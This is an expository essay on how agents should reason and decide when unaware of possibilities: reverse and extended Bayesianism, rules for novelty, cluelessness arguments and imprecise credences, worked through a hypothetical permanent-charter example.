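In the charter example, the odds of good rules to bad are four to one and must stay that way. Suppose the utility of fixing a charter is −400 if officials then reinterpret it.

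| Credence in reinterpretation | Rules good | Rules bad | Expected utility of Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet conceived of | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −32 |

Fix is better than Leave if the agent's credence in reinterpretation is below about 0.13. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine that credence, so the agent can follow the rule and still not know whether to fix the charter.

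The rule's result also depends on how the agent described its options beforehand. Suppose the agent had used "bad" for any way the charter might do harm. Reinterpretation would then have been a special case of a bad charter, and a credence of 0.1 in it would have come entirely out of the 0.2 credence in a bad charter. The agent's credence in a good charter would have stayed at 0.8, and Fix would have been worth 30 instead of 14. It seems odd that so much depends on a choice of words. Piermont notes that an agent can turn every addition into a split by reserving a state from the start for whatever it doesn't yet understand. But the agent then needs a credence for that state, and a way to choose while it knows that something may be missing.

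### How much probability should a new possibility get?

Statisticians have studied the related question of how likely the next animal caught is to belong to a species nobody has seen, given those caught so far. The oldest explicit answer is probably Augustus De Morgan's, from 1838. It works like an urn that starts with one black ball. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour.

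Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects such rules with reverse Bayesianism. After T observations of *k* different kinds, the most general rule he discusses gives

P(new kind) = (α*k* + θ) / (T + θ)

P(known kind *j*) = (*n*ⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where *n*ⱼ is the number of times kind *j* has turned up. A higher θ makes novelty more likely at the outset, and a higher α makes each past surprise count for more. De Morgan's rule is the case where α is 0 and θ is 1.

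For example, suppose the agent has studied nine ordinary constitutions that failed, six through coups and three through secession. By De Morgan's rule, the next failure has a 1/10 chance of being of a new kind, a 6/10 chance of being a coup and a 3/10 chance of being a secession. If α is 0.5 instead, the chance of a new kind doubles to 2/10. In either case, the ratio between the chances of a coup and a secession doesn't change when a new kind of failure appears, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

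Schipper proves that an expected utility maximiser will follow the general rule if its preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must not rule out any pattern of repeats and novelties, and must consider two patterns equally likely if they differ only in order. Its credence in a known kind must depend only on the number of observations and how often that kind has appeared, and its credence in a new kind only on the number of observations and the number of kinds seen so far. α and θ can be worked out from how the agent would bet, so two agents with the same evidence may reasonably disagree about them.

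These rules help less with the charter than they seem to. They assume that each observation comes from the same sort of process, but a permanent charter may not fail in the ways that ordinary constitutions do. The 1/10 also covers every unseen kind of failure, so it is only an upper limit on the credence for any one kind, such as reinterpretation. And the rules address only whether something new will happen, not how bad it would be.

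Other rules for novelty violate reverse Bayesianism. Under a rule Kuipers proposed in 1973, the odds of one known kind to another are (*n*ᵢ + λ/*k*) to (*n*ⱼ + λ/*k*), where *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the number of observed cases of each kind, *k* is the number of known kinds, and λ is a positive constant. If λ is 6 and the agent has observed six coups and three secessions, the odds of a coup to a secession are 9 to 6 when it knows of two kinds of failure and 8 to 5 when it knows of three. Discovering a new kind thus makes the more frequent of the old kinds more likely relative to the other.

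Becker and colleagues (2022) have studied reverse Bayesianism experimentally. Bets can test all these rules, and a bet on "something new" can do so without revealing what the new thing might be. After the nine failures, a risk-neutral person who follows De Morgan's rule would pay 1 for a ticket worth 10 if the next failure is of a new kind, and 6 for a ticket worth 10 if it is a coup. If she then sees a new kind of failure, the prices of the coup and secession tickets should both fall, but the coup ticket should still cost twice as much.

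### When the ratios should change

Philosophers including Mahtani (2021), Steele and Stefánsson (2021) and de Canson (2024) have also examined reverse Bayesianism. The charter example can show two ways it may go wrong.

Before the agent thinks of reinterpretation, it has a credence of 0.2 that the rules are bad. It has the same credence that the charter will do harm, because bad rules are the only cause of harm it has considered. Then it thinks of reinterpretation and gives it a credence of 0.1. Its credence in bad rules falls to 0.18, but its credence in harm rises to 0.28. The ratio of its credence in harm to its credence in bad rules has risen from 1 to about 1.56, even though the agent understood both propositions all along.

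A defender of the rule can reply that it applies to sets of states, and that before the discovery both propositions corresponded to the same set. As Piermont explains, when the agent adds a state, the rule requires only that its credences conditional on the old states stay the same. Conditional on those states, its credences in bad rules and in harm are both still 0.2. This reply works, but it treats two propositions as one because they were true in the same states, which is one of the two assumptions that caused problems for models of unawareness. And the agent presumably cares about whether the charter will do harm, but the rule no longer constrains its credence in that.

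The other case is harder. Suppose the agent began with a credence of 0.5 that the charter was good, and its advisers then approved the draft unanimously. The agent thought unanimous approval had a probability of 0.8 if the charter was good and 0.2 if it was bad, so it raised its credence to 0.8. Now it occurs to the agent that the advisers may have been too frightened to object, in which case they would have approved anything. Suppose it would have given this possibility a credence of 0.5 before hearing from them. The probability of unanimous approval was then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 for a good charter and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 for a bad one, so the agent's credence that the charter is good should fall to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

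The odds have fallen from 4:1 to 3:2, although the agent has only split its old states by whether the advisers were frightened. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds at 4:1, a credence of 0.8. The difference matters for the decision because Fix is now worth only 20, while paying 10 to wait for conclusive evidence is worth 50.

Piermont gives a similar case about a card game. A player thinks his opponent is probably irrational, because her moves make no sense under the rules he knows. He then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing definite about either, but now thinks it much more likely that she has been playing sensibly by other rules. Piermont relates this to the "problem of old evidence" in the philosophy of science, the question of how a new idea can gain or lose support from facts that people already knew.

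How the agent became aware of the new possibility may also change the ratios. If a rival points out that officials could reinterpret the charter, the agent also learns something about the rival. Schipper mentions such strategic situations, and adds that a transformative experience may change how someone understands the possibilities she already had in mind.

### Unforeseen evidence

Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, covers cases where an agent becomes aware of something new and learns from evidence at the same time. The agent first keeps its old credences and extends them to the new, finer possibilities. It then conditionalizes on the evidence.

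In his example, a patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which the patient had never heard of, and that tests have ruled out the second. Suppose the patient first divides his credence in C equally, giving each variant 1/8. Ruling out the second leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that total gives new credences of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. If he had divided his credence in C differently, his new credence in A could have been anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3.

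Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two old events may change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them. Piermont shows that this is equivalent to a condition on bets. If the patient would rather win a prize on "A or B" than the same prize on C, the doctor's news must not reverse his preference, because the news doesn't rule out any part of A or B. If an agent follows the rule at each step in a series of discoveries, the overall change in its beliefs also follows the rule, provided that it never learns anything it had considered impossible.

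But extended Bayesianism doesn't settle the case of the frightened advisers. The agent has ruled out nothing, since the charter may still be good or bad and the advisers frightened or not. The second step therefore has no effect, and the rule requires the agent to keep its credence at 0.8, just as reverse Bayesianism does. The agent has also learned that it used to be unaware that the advisers might be frightened, but that fact is compatible with both a good charter and a bad one, and the agent had no earlier credence linking it to either. Piermont's rule lets the agent respond to such evidence with any new credences, as long as it doesn't give a positive probability to a possibility it had given a probability of 0.

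Piermont considers this a virtue. He compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts, and thinks a general rule shouldn't decide how people interpret them. But this means the rule gives the least guidance when a discovery affects everything the agent believed. In the case of the advisers, the agent could do better by going back to its credence before the evidence and reconsidering what the evidence showed. To do that, it must judge what it would have thought if it had been aware of the new possibility from the start. People may find this hard to do honestly, and they face the same difficulty when they ask whether to keep a commitment made in ignorance.

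In the 2025 version of his paper, Schipper suggests that agents who know there are things they can't conceive of may be so uncertain that they need imprecise credences rather than single probabilities.

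## How should an agent choose when it knows it may have missed something?

An agent often has to choose knowing that its lists are probably incomplete but not what is missing from them. In the charter example, Wait is the best of Fix, Leave and Wait, with an expected utility of 70. But suppose the agent has never thought of a charter that lapses after some years unless people renew it. A good charter of this kind would be worth 90, a little less than a permanent one, because people might fail to renew it. A bad one would be worth only −5, because people would let it lapse. The expected utility of a renewable charter is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−5) = 71, which is higher than that of any option on the agent's list, and the agent can miss it even if all its calculations are correct.

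An agent that overlooks the expiring charter loses 1 unit if it waits and 11 if it chooses Fix. If it waits, it may also think of the charter next year and adopt it then, but after Fix the idea would be useless.

### Searching for missing options

Economists and computer scientists often model repeated choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the agent chooses an action, which yields a reward and leads to the next state with some probability. Existing algorithms can learn to act almost optimally by trial and error, provided the agent knows which actions it can take. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that condition and gives the agent an extra action, "explore", which may reveal an action it was unaware of.

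Let D(*t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt at exploring succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability may rise with each failure, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less of the surface left to check. It stays constant if the agent tests combinations at random from a finite set. It may also fall, as when a mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof becomes more inclined to think that none exists.

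The chance of still having found nothing after *t* attempts is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(*t*))

Halpern and his co-authors prove that the agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is a fixed chance that the agent never finds the action, and no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one.

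Suppose the agent with the charter makes one attempt a month to find a better option. The table gives the chance that it still has not found the expiring charter.

| Chance of success in month *t* | After 9 months | After 99 months | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.39 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |

The last row is an example from Halpern and colleagues. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what it would be worth, but still has a one-in-two chance of never finding it. Similarly, a mathematician can know how valuable a proof would be without knowing how it goes. Even eventual success may take a long time. In the middle row, the agent needs more than eight years to reduce its chance of failure to 1 per cent. With some slower-growing sums, the time needed increases exponentially as the agent demands more certainty.

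These results fit the charter imperfectly because they concern the average reward over an unlimited period, where the time spent exploring eventually stops mattering, and they assume that exploring leaves the agent's situation unchanged. The agent with the charter makes one main choice and may lose the ability to make it while searching. It could try to calculate the value of a search. A month of searching with a one-in-four chance of finding the expiring charter would be worth 2.75 to an agent that would otherwise choose Fix, and 0.25 to one that would otherwise wait. But this calculation requires figures for D and for the value of an option the agent hasn't thought of. The model takes D as given, as the agent's subjective probability, and does not specify how the agent should arrive at it.

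### A disaster with no description

A missing state can do much more damage than a missing option. Suppose that some state the agent has not conceived of has probability *c*, that Fix would have a utility of −10,000 in it, and that Leave would still be worth 0. If the odds between the agent's existing states stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires, the expected utility of Fix is

60(1 − *c*) − 10,000*c*

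This is negative once *c* exceeds about 0.6 per cent. The threshold would be about 5.7 per cent if the loss were 1,000 and about 0.06 per cent if it were 100,000.

A very small allowance for the unknown can therefore change the agent's choice. But the same reasoning works against any option. If Leave were equally likely to lead to an unconceived disaster of the same size, the two chances would cancel and Fix would again be better. Fix might also have benefits that nobody has thought of. If the chance of such a benefit, worth 10,000, were *b*, the agent should choose Leave only if *c* exceeded *b* by roughly 0.6 percentage points. So the agent has to judge a small difference between two probabilities when it can't estimate either of them.

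### Could any figure be justified?

The simplest approach is to add a catch-all state, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a credence and a utility, so that the agent can still maximise expected utility. But the agent has no good way to choose that utility. It assigned −100 to a bad charter by considering how people would live under it, and it can't do this for a state it can't describe. It would also have to revise the catch-all's utility whenever it discovered something in it, since the discovery would remove that possibility from the catch-all and suggest what else might be there.

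A record of past surprises gives the credence a firmer basis. By De Morgan's rule, described in the last section, an agent that has seen T cases without a surprise should assign a probability of 1/(T + 1) to a surprise in the next one. For this to fall below the threshold of 0.6 per cent, the agent would need at least 167 cases, and there aren't that many permanent charters to study. The agent could instead look at its own deliberations and count how often a new consideration has reversed its view of the charter. If this happened five times in the first month and not once in the last two years, that is some evidence that its view has settled, though the agent may equally have run out of ideas.

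Much therefore depends on how good the agent's search was. Suppose the agent starts with a 2 per cent credence that Fix would cause a disaster it hasn't foreseen, then searches hard for such a danger and finds none. If the search had a 75 per cent chance of exposing a real danger, the agent's credence should fall to about 0.5 per cent, which is low enough to make Fix acceptable. If the chance was only 50 per cent, the credence should fall to about 1 per cent, which is still too high. This explains part of the disagreement between people who find a fruitless search reassuring and people who don't, though neither side can say where the initial 2 per cent came from.

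The agent could use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and Awareness*, give the example of a government that must choose between a cheap hygiene campaign and a quarantine at the start of an epidemic. Trials of the campaign in other countries have produced success rates that differ too much to be due to chance, so some unrecognised difference between the countries (in the example, household size) must explain them. If the government averages the trials, its figure will almost certainly be wrong for its own country. It could weight each trial by how similar the other country is to its own, but the weights would be guesses that it couldn't justify to anybody who guessed differently.

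Grant and his co-authors instead give the government one probability function for each form the unrecognised factor might take. The campaign's chance of success is 7/11 (about 0.64) on one function and 9/26 (about 0.35) on the other. Once the government realises that the factor is household size, and gives the more favourable form a probability of 11/24, the two functions merge into one, which puts the chance of success at 23/48 (about 0.48). In their model, greater awareness always narrows the range of probabilities, and a fully aware agent has a single probability function.

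The model assumes that the government's range matches what the government would believe under each possibility if it were aware of the missing factor. The foreign trials make this fairly plausible, but the agent with the charter has no trials to go by. The government also knows that the campaign will either contain the disease or fail to, and is ignorant only of the causes. With an undescribed disaster worth −10,000, the agent has not thought of the outcome either.

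### Precaution

A precautionary rule is meant to guide the agent without a figure for *c*. One such rule might be to avoid acts that could have terrible unforeseen effects when a more familiar alternative is available. The best argument for such a rule is that some options are more likely than others to bring surprises. People have lived for a long time under the arrangements that Leave would continue, so many of the ways those arrangements can go wrong are already known, whereas nobody has lived under the permanent charter. This is a reason to think *c* is larger for Fix than for Leave, even if the agent can't say by how much.

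The argument is weaker if the society is changing quickly, because the old arrangements will then face conditions as unfamiliar as any the charter would face. It also leaves out unforeseen benefits. An agent that counts only bad surprises will reject almost anything new, including charters that would have turned out better than expected.

The expiring charter offers a way round this difficulty. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1 per cent to an undescribed effect of introducing a charter. If the charter is permanent, the outcome is worth 10,000 or −10,000 when the effect occurs, depending on whether it is good or bad. If the charter can expire, people can keep most of a good effect by renewing it, for 9,900, and can end a bad one after a loss of 500. The expected utilities are then:

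| | If the unforeseen effect is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | 159.4 | −40.6 |
| Expiring charter | 169.3 | 65.3 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The expiring charter is best in both columns, so the agent can choose it without deciding which column is right. Under this version of precaution, the agent prefers acts that leave room to respond to surprises, good or bad, rather than simply doing nothing. The charter leaves that room only if people notice the effect before renewal and the effect ends when the charter does.

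### DiGiovanni's argument

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates an argument DiGiovanni first made in 2025, with a much more sweeping conclusion. It concerns impartial altruists, who want to make the world better and give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni argues that, because of unawareness, these aims give them no justification for preferring any act to any other. The argument has three premises.

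- *The normative premise*: an impartial altruist is justified in preferring A to B only if she has reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in favour of A is not enough, unless she can say why the rule should track those consequences.
- *The conceptual premise*: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect her idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with B. She should not assign A and B precise expected values, and she should not force herself to make a best guess about which is better either.
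- *The empirical premise*: because of unawareness, our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts really is that coarse.

DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" for both outcomes that nobody has thought of, which belong in the catch-all, and outcomes that people have thought of only in outline. For example, "humans settle other planets" includes an enormous number of possible futures, some wonderful and some horrific, so an altruist who has only the outline can't say how good or bad that outcome would be.

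To compare acts anyway, he replaces expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. The altruist lists the hypotheses she is aware of and adds the catch-all. She imagines more detailed versions of each and gives every version a value. Since she can't say exactly how likely the versions are, she uses a set of probability functions, each giving the act its own expected value. One act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set. If each act does better under some of the functions, they are incomparable. If each column in the table above is one function, Fix and Leave are incomparable, while the expiring charter is better than both.

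His worked example is research on AI control, meaning measures to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful aims. Suppose the research lowers the probability of a future run by rogue AI systems by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of one run by benevolent humans by 1 point, of one run by malevolent humans by 0.1, and of everything else by 0.9. Let the values of these futures be 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in arbitrary units. The research then has an expected value of

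−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058

If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both figures reasonable, because "benevolent humans are in charge" leaves open how wisely they would think about ethics and how well they would cooperate. He sees no principled way to weigh the two figures, so he concludes that the altruist can't call the research better or worse than doing nothing. He calls his ranges wild guesses. Someone with narrower ranges could reach a definite answer, so the example shows that severe imprecision leads to this conclusion, but not that the imprecision must be so severe.

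His case for severe imprecision begins with everyday choices. A person eating a sandwich doesn't have to worry that some mechanism she hasn't thought of will make it deadly, because she knows roughly how sandwiches and bodies work and has eaten many sandwiches safely. We have neither that understanding nor that experience when we judge effects on the whole future. Nobody has observed a civilisation spreading through space, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of medieval people who wanted to help distant generations. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of helping to bring about the scientific revolution. The ideas people do think of are also a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting and whom they talk to.

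DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which acts are better for the world as a whole. Suspending judgement differs from indifference. An agent who is indifferent between two acts would choose either one if it were slightly improved, whereas incomparable acts usually remain incomparable after a small improvement. DiGiovanni thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, which don't require them to judge the total consequences.

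### Replies about the evidence

Some critics accept that we are unaware of a great deal but think it makes no difference on average. DiGiovanni attributes this view to MacAskill and Nate Soares. On this view, if the altruist has no idea whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall, she should assume they cancel out. In the table, this means averaging the two columns, which gives Fix 59.4. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from being confident that the good and bad effects balance exactly. Discovering a new danger also upsets the balance, because it is evidence about what else she may have missed. He seems right that symmetry needs its own argument, but it is less clear that rough symmetry would be a bad assumption for an agent that has found about as many hidden benefits as hidden dangers.

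Another critic, Lewis, points out that good forecasters do better than chance on complicated geopolitical questions without modelling every causal path. If intuitions about which acts are best for the world were even slightly better than chance, that might be enough to act on. But forecasters learn whether they were right, which nobody will ever do for the total consequences of an act. DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is some evidence for our intuitions. He thinks there is also evidence that our intuitions track other things, such as biases in what occurs to us, and that it is unclear how to weigh the two kinds of evidence.

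The argument may also call for suspending judgement too often. Ngo objects that people lack precise models and overlook things even in simple decisions, where nobody thinks they should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni replies that they should do so only once a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* questions how clear this line is, and rejects the most radical reading of his claim, on which we should always suspend judgement about what promotes the impartial good. The line is also hard to apply in the charter example. If the catch-all has a credence of 1 per cent, Fix and Leave are incomparable. At half a per cent, Fix is worth at least 9.7 and is therefore better than Leave, so an agent that can't tell which credence is right can't tell whether to suspend judgement.

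### Ignoring unawareness

The altruist might ignore unawareness for pragmatic reasons. Suppose she assumes from the start that any two of her options usually differ only modestly in value, by about as much as the differences that matter in a single person's life. She will then give little weight to an argument for an enormous effect unless the evidence for it is strong. Statisticians similarly avoid fitting their models to random noise.

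If the prior is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*, and an estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *e*, the agent should multiply the estimate by *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). Suppose *s* is 100. A speculative argument that Fix would do 10,000 units of harm, with an *e* of 10,000, then lowers the value of Fix by only about 1. A well-supported estimate that Fix would do 60 units of good, with an *e* of 10, falls only to 59.4. Adding the two parts gives Fix a value of about 58.4.

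One argument for choosing such a prior uses the example of a gambler who has drawn 99 balls from a box of 100, all of them red. If she began by treating every possible arrangement of red and blue as equally likely, she should still give the last ball a 50 per cent chance of being blue. If she began by favouring simple patterns, she should think it is almost certainly red. Even if she can find no purely intellectual reason to prefer either starting point, she can still decide to act as if simple patterns were more likely, because otherwise she could never learn anything from the balls she has drawn about those still in the box.

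This works for the gambler because she risks nothing. If every arrangement really was equally likely, a bet on red is as good as a bet on blue. But if the agent with the charter uses a standard deviation of 100 when 10,000 would have been right, it will treat the speculative argument as a loss of 1 instead of 5,000. This is a serious objection to using the approach for an irreversible act, because speculative arguments may be the only warning the agent gets. A prior based on ordinary choices also seems a poor guide to an unusual choice like a permanent charter. The approach is easier to defend for a decision like donating to prevent malaria, where much of the benefit is measurable.

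DiGiovanni adds that "ignore it" is ambiguous. Someone who rejects the normative premise, and thinks altruists may set aside the consequences they are clueless about, should arguably favour helping people in the near term. Someone who rejects the conceptual premise, and thinks altruists should always form a best guess, should take into account as many far-fetched considerations as possible.

### Replies about the decision rule

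Other critics accept the ignorance but dispute what follows from it. Several wrote for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held in August 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. The accompanying competition drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds and withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

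Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that DiGiovanni's conclusion fails even if altruists have sets of probability functions. The charter example, without the expiring charter, can illustrate the argument. Suppose the agent could also adopt a weakened charter, worth 20 if the unforeseen effect is good and −30 if it is bad. Neither Fix nor Leave is better than the weakened charter in both cases. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between Fix and Leave, its expected utility is 79.7 in the good case and −20.3 in the bad one, both higher than with the weakened charter. The agent is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the weakened charter, so some preferences are justified after all.

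Thornley also suggests a partial rule. The agent should exclude acts that are not best on any of its probability functions, and pick one that is uniquely best on at least one. One of the judges considered this very weak support for choosing an act, because the act may look terrible on the other functions. Fix has this problem because it is the best of the three acts in the good case and the worst in the bad one, and the agent can't undo it.

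Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that justification comes in degrees. DiGiovanni's rule is all or nothing, so a single probability function that ranks two acts differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into incomparability. Vinding proposes several measures, one of which divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Fix runs from −40.6 to 159.4, with a midpoint of 59.4 and a half-width of 100, while Leave is always 0. The measure is therefore 0.594 in favour of Fix. A figure above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap. One judge wasn't sure how a matter of degree could settle whether to prefer one act to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question. Another judge mainly worried that the ends of the ranges are too vague for the measure to help. If the worst unforeseen loss were 30,000 instead of 10,000,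 the midpoint would fall to −40.6 and the measure would favour Leave. An agent with no idea how bad the undescribed disaster could be has no reason to prefer either estimate of the loss.

The other second-place essay, published under the name "Impartial Partially", defends bottom-up bracketing. The altruist asks which act would be better for each individual, sets aside the individuals for whom she has no idea, and goes by the rest, rather than adding up all the consequences first. This would let her act on foreseeable benefits to people alive today. The judges praised the essay, but one doubted that the method would settle many real choices, because an act may also have foreseeable effects, some good and some bad, on many people in the far future. The method also looks ill-suited to a permanent charter, because the people she would set aside are mostly those who will live under it furthest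 in the future.

### Which premises need the whole future?

Of DiGiovanni's premises, the empirical one depends most on the agent caring about total consequences. He accepts that people understand many local matters well enough to compare their options, so his conclusion may not apply at all to an agent that cares only about the next few decades in its own society. His normative premise, as he states it, is also about total consequences. Under a local version, the agent would have to justify its preference by the expected effects on the people it cares about, which is much easier.

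The conceptual premise applies on any scale. A person who wakes in a strange laboratory and must press one of two unlabelled buttons may be unable to compare them, even if she cares only about the next minute. Scale matters because it usually determines how much an agent understands.

A permanent charter is harder to judge, even for an agent that cares only about its own society. Nobody will be able to repeal it, so the agent has to consider how it would work in centuries it can't picture. If the charter expires, the agent can mostly confine itself to the period before renewal, which it understands much better. An expiry date helps an impartial altruist less. A charter that lapses after twenty years may still affect who holds power, which children are born and what people believe long afterwards, and if it does, the reassuring figures in the table no longer hold. DiGiovanni extends the same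 doubt to doing more research, which also has distant effects that the altruist can't foresee.

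## Should thin evidence be met with a range of probabilities?

The agent with the charter started with a credence of exactly 0.8 that the charter was good, though it had no record of past permanent charters. Suppose it reviews its evidence and finds that it could defend any figure between 0.4 and 0.95, but none over the others. Fix is better than Leave if the probability *p* of a good charter is above 0.5, and better than Wait if *p* is above 0.9, so the evidence doesn't settle which act is best. The agent could act on a best guess, such as 0.8, or adopt the whole range as its credence.

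### What an imprecise credence is

Thin evidence doesn't always suggest a range. We know very little about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a credence of about 0.5 is clearly right. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, contrasts this with a case in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. We have no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetry to help us estimate how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers think no exact credence is right here, and that a reasonable person's credence would cover a range, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.8.

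A person with a set of probability functions instead of one considers one claim more likely than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher probability. For the agent with the charter, *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.95 across the set. The agent therefore doesn't consider the charter more likely to be good than bad, or less likely, or equally likely.

Having an imprecise credence is different from being unsure which precise credence is right. If an agent thought that 0.4 and 0.95 were equally likely to be the right figure, it could average them and act on 0.675. An agent with an imprecise credence has no weights for taking an average. It also responds differently to weak evidence. Suppose a historian's opinion multiplies the odds that a charter is good by 1.2. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 will now consider the charter more likely to be good than bad. An agent with the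 range from 0.4 to 0.95 will move the ends to about 0.44 and 0.96, and still can't say which is more likely. To consider the charter more likely to be good, it would need evidence that multiplied the odds by more than 1.5.

### Why adopt a range?

James Joyce, one of the best-known defenders of imprecise credences, argued in 2005 and 2010 that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should not assign exact probabilities. On his view, a person's set should contain every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. Elga explains that supporters of the view would give the same advice about the bag to someone with unlimited computing power, so the view doesn't depend on people having limited time or brainpower.

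DiGiovanni argues for imprecise probabilities mainly on the grounds that precise ones would be arbitrary. Estimating whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe means weighing several considerations. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also help less careful developers who ignore it. General principles, such as fitting the evidence and preferring simpler hypotheses, rule out some ways of weighing these considerations but leave many others. Anyone who gives an exact probability has therefore chosen some of the weights for no reason.

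Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities doesn't solve this. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube's side is shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

Critics point out that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. If the agent's range stopped at 0.89 instead of 0.95, Wait would be the best act on every probability function in the range, so the agent would have no reason to consider Fix. DiGiovanni replies that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that its ends are vague in the same way as the number of grains that make a heap. This is a fair defence of the range as a description of the agent's beliefs, but it helps less when the decision depends on where the range ends.

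Keeping every function that the evidence doesn't exclude may also stop an agent from learning. An agent with almost no evidence might have to start with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If its advisers' approval then multiplies the odds of a good charter by 4, each function changes, but the set still covers the same range. A function that started at 0.01 moves to about 0.04, and one that started at 0.0025 moves to about 0.01. The range from 0.4 to 0.95 would narrow to between about 0.73 and 0.99, but an agent can start with that range only if it excludes the more extreme functions on some ground other than evidence.

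Joyce faces a further difficulty because he also holds that credences are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, i.e. their closeness to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't hold both views. A scoring rule measures accuracy, and it is strictly proper if everybody expects their own credences to score better than any others. Their argument builds on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise credences. It doesn't affect people who defend ranges without basing rationality on accuracy.

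### Why settle on a single number?

The simplest argument for a best guess is that the agent has to choose. If it chooses Fix over Wait, it acts as if *p* were at least 0.9, so it may as well ask whether *p* is that high. Supporters of ranges answer that a choice needn't express a belief about probability, since the agent may choose for other reasons, such as a promise to its people.

A set of functions alone also seems to leave out how plausible the agent finds each one. The agent may find 0.7 much more plausible than 0.95, but the set doesn't record that difference. Some philosophers therefore think that the agent should have precise credences about which figure its evidence supports. If it gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the figures 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, its overall credence is 0.69, and it should wait.

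The weights may be as arbitrary as the credence they replace, but the agent may not need exact ones. Suppose it is sure only that 0.95 deserves no more than half the weight and that the rest should go to figures of 0.7 or less. Its overall credence then can't exceed 0.825, so Wait is best for any weights that fit those limits. An agent that treated every function alike would not have reached this conclusion.

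Elga's argument for precision is more ambitious. He claims that there is no plausible account of how imprecise credences should guide action. Assessing this claim requires looking at the rules that decision theorists have proposed.

### Four decision rules

If waiting again reduces the payoff by 10 and reveals whether the charter is good, Fix is worth 200*p* − 100 and Wait is worth 100*p* − 10.

| | If *p* is 0.4 | If *p* is 0.95 |
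|---|---|---|
| Fix | −20 | 90 |
| Wait | 30 | 85 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The four main rules are:

- *Maxmin expected utility* (also called Γ-maximin): choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- *The Hurwicz rule*: score each act by α × its highest expected utility + (1 − α) × its lowest, and choose the act with the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's optimism.
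- *Maximality*: an act is permissible unless some other available act has a higher expected utility on every function.
- *E-admissibility*: an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function. Isaac Levi is its most prominent defender.

They give these results:

| | If the agent can wait | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Wait | Leave |
| Hurwicz | Wait, unless α is at least 0.91 | Fix, if α is above 0.18 |
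| Maximality | Fix or Wait | Fix or Leave |
| E-admissibility | Fix or Wait | Fix or Leave |

Maxmin selects Wait because 30 is the highest figure in the column for 0.4. Maximality excludes Leave when the agent can wait, since Wait is better on every function, but it permits Fix because Fix is better than Wait when *p* is above 0.9. Maximality compares acts function by function, so it can rank two acts even when their ranges overlap. If the agent could get the same information for 9 instead of 10, investigating would range from 31 to 86 at the lower price and from 30 to 85 at the higher one. Investigating at the lower price is better on every function, so maximality excludes paying the higher price.

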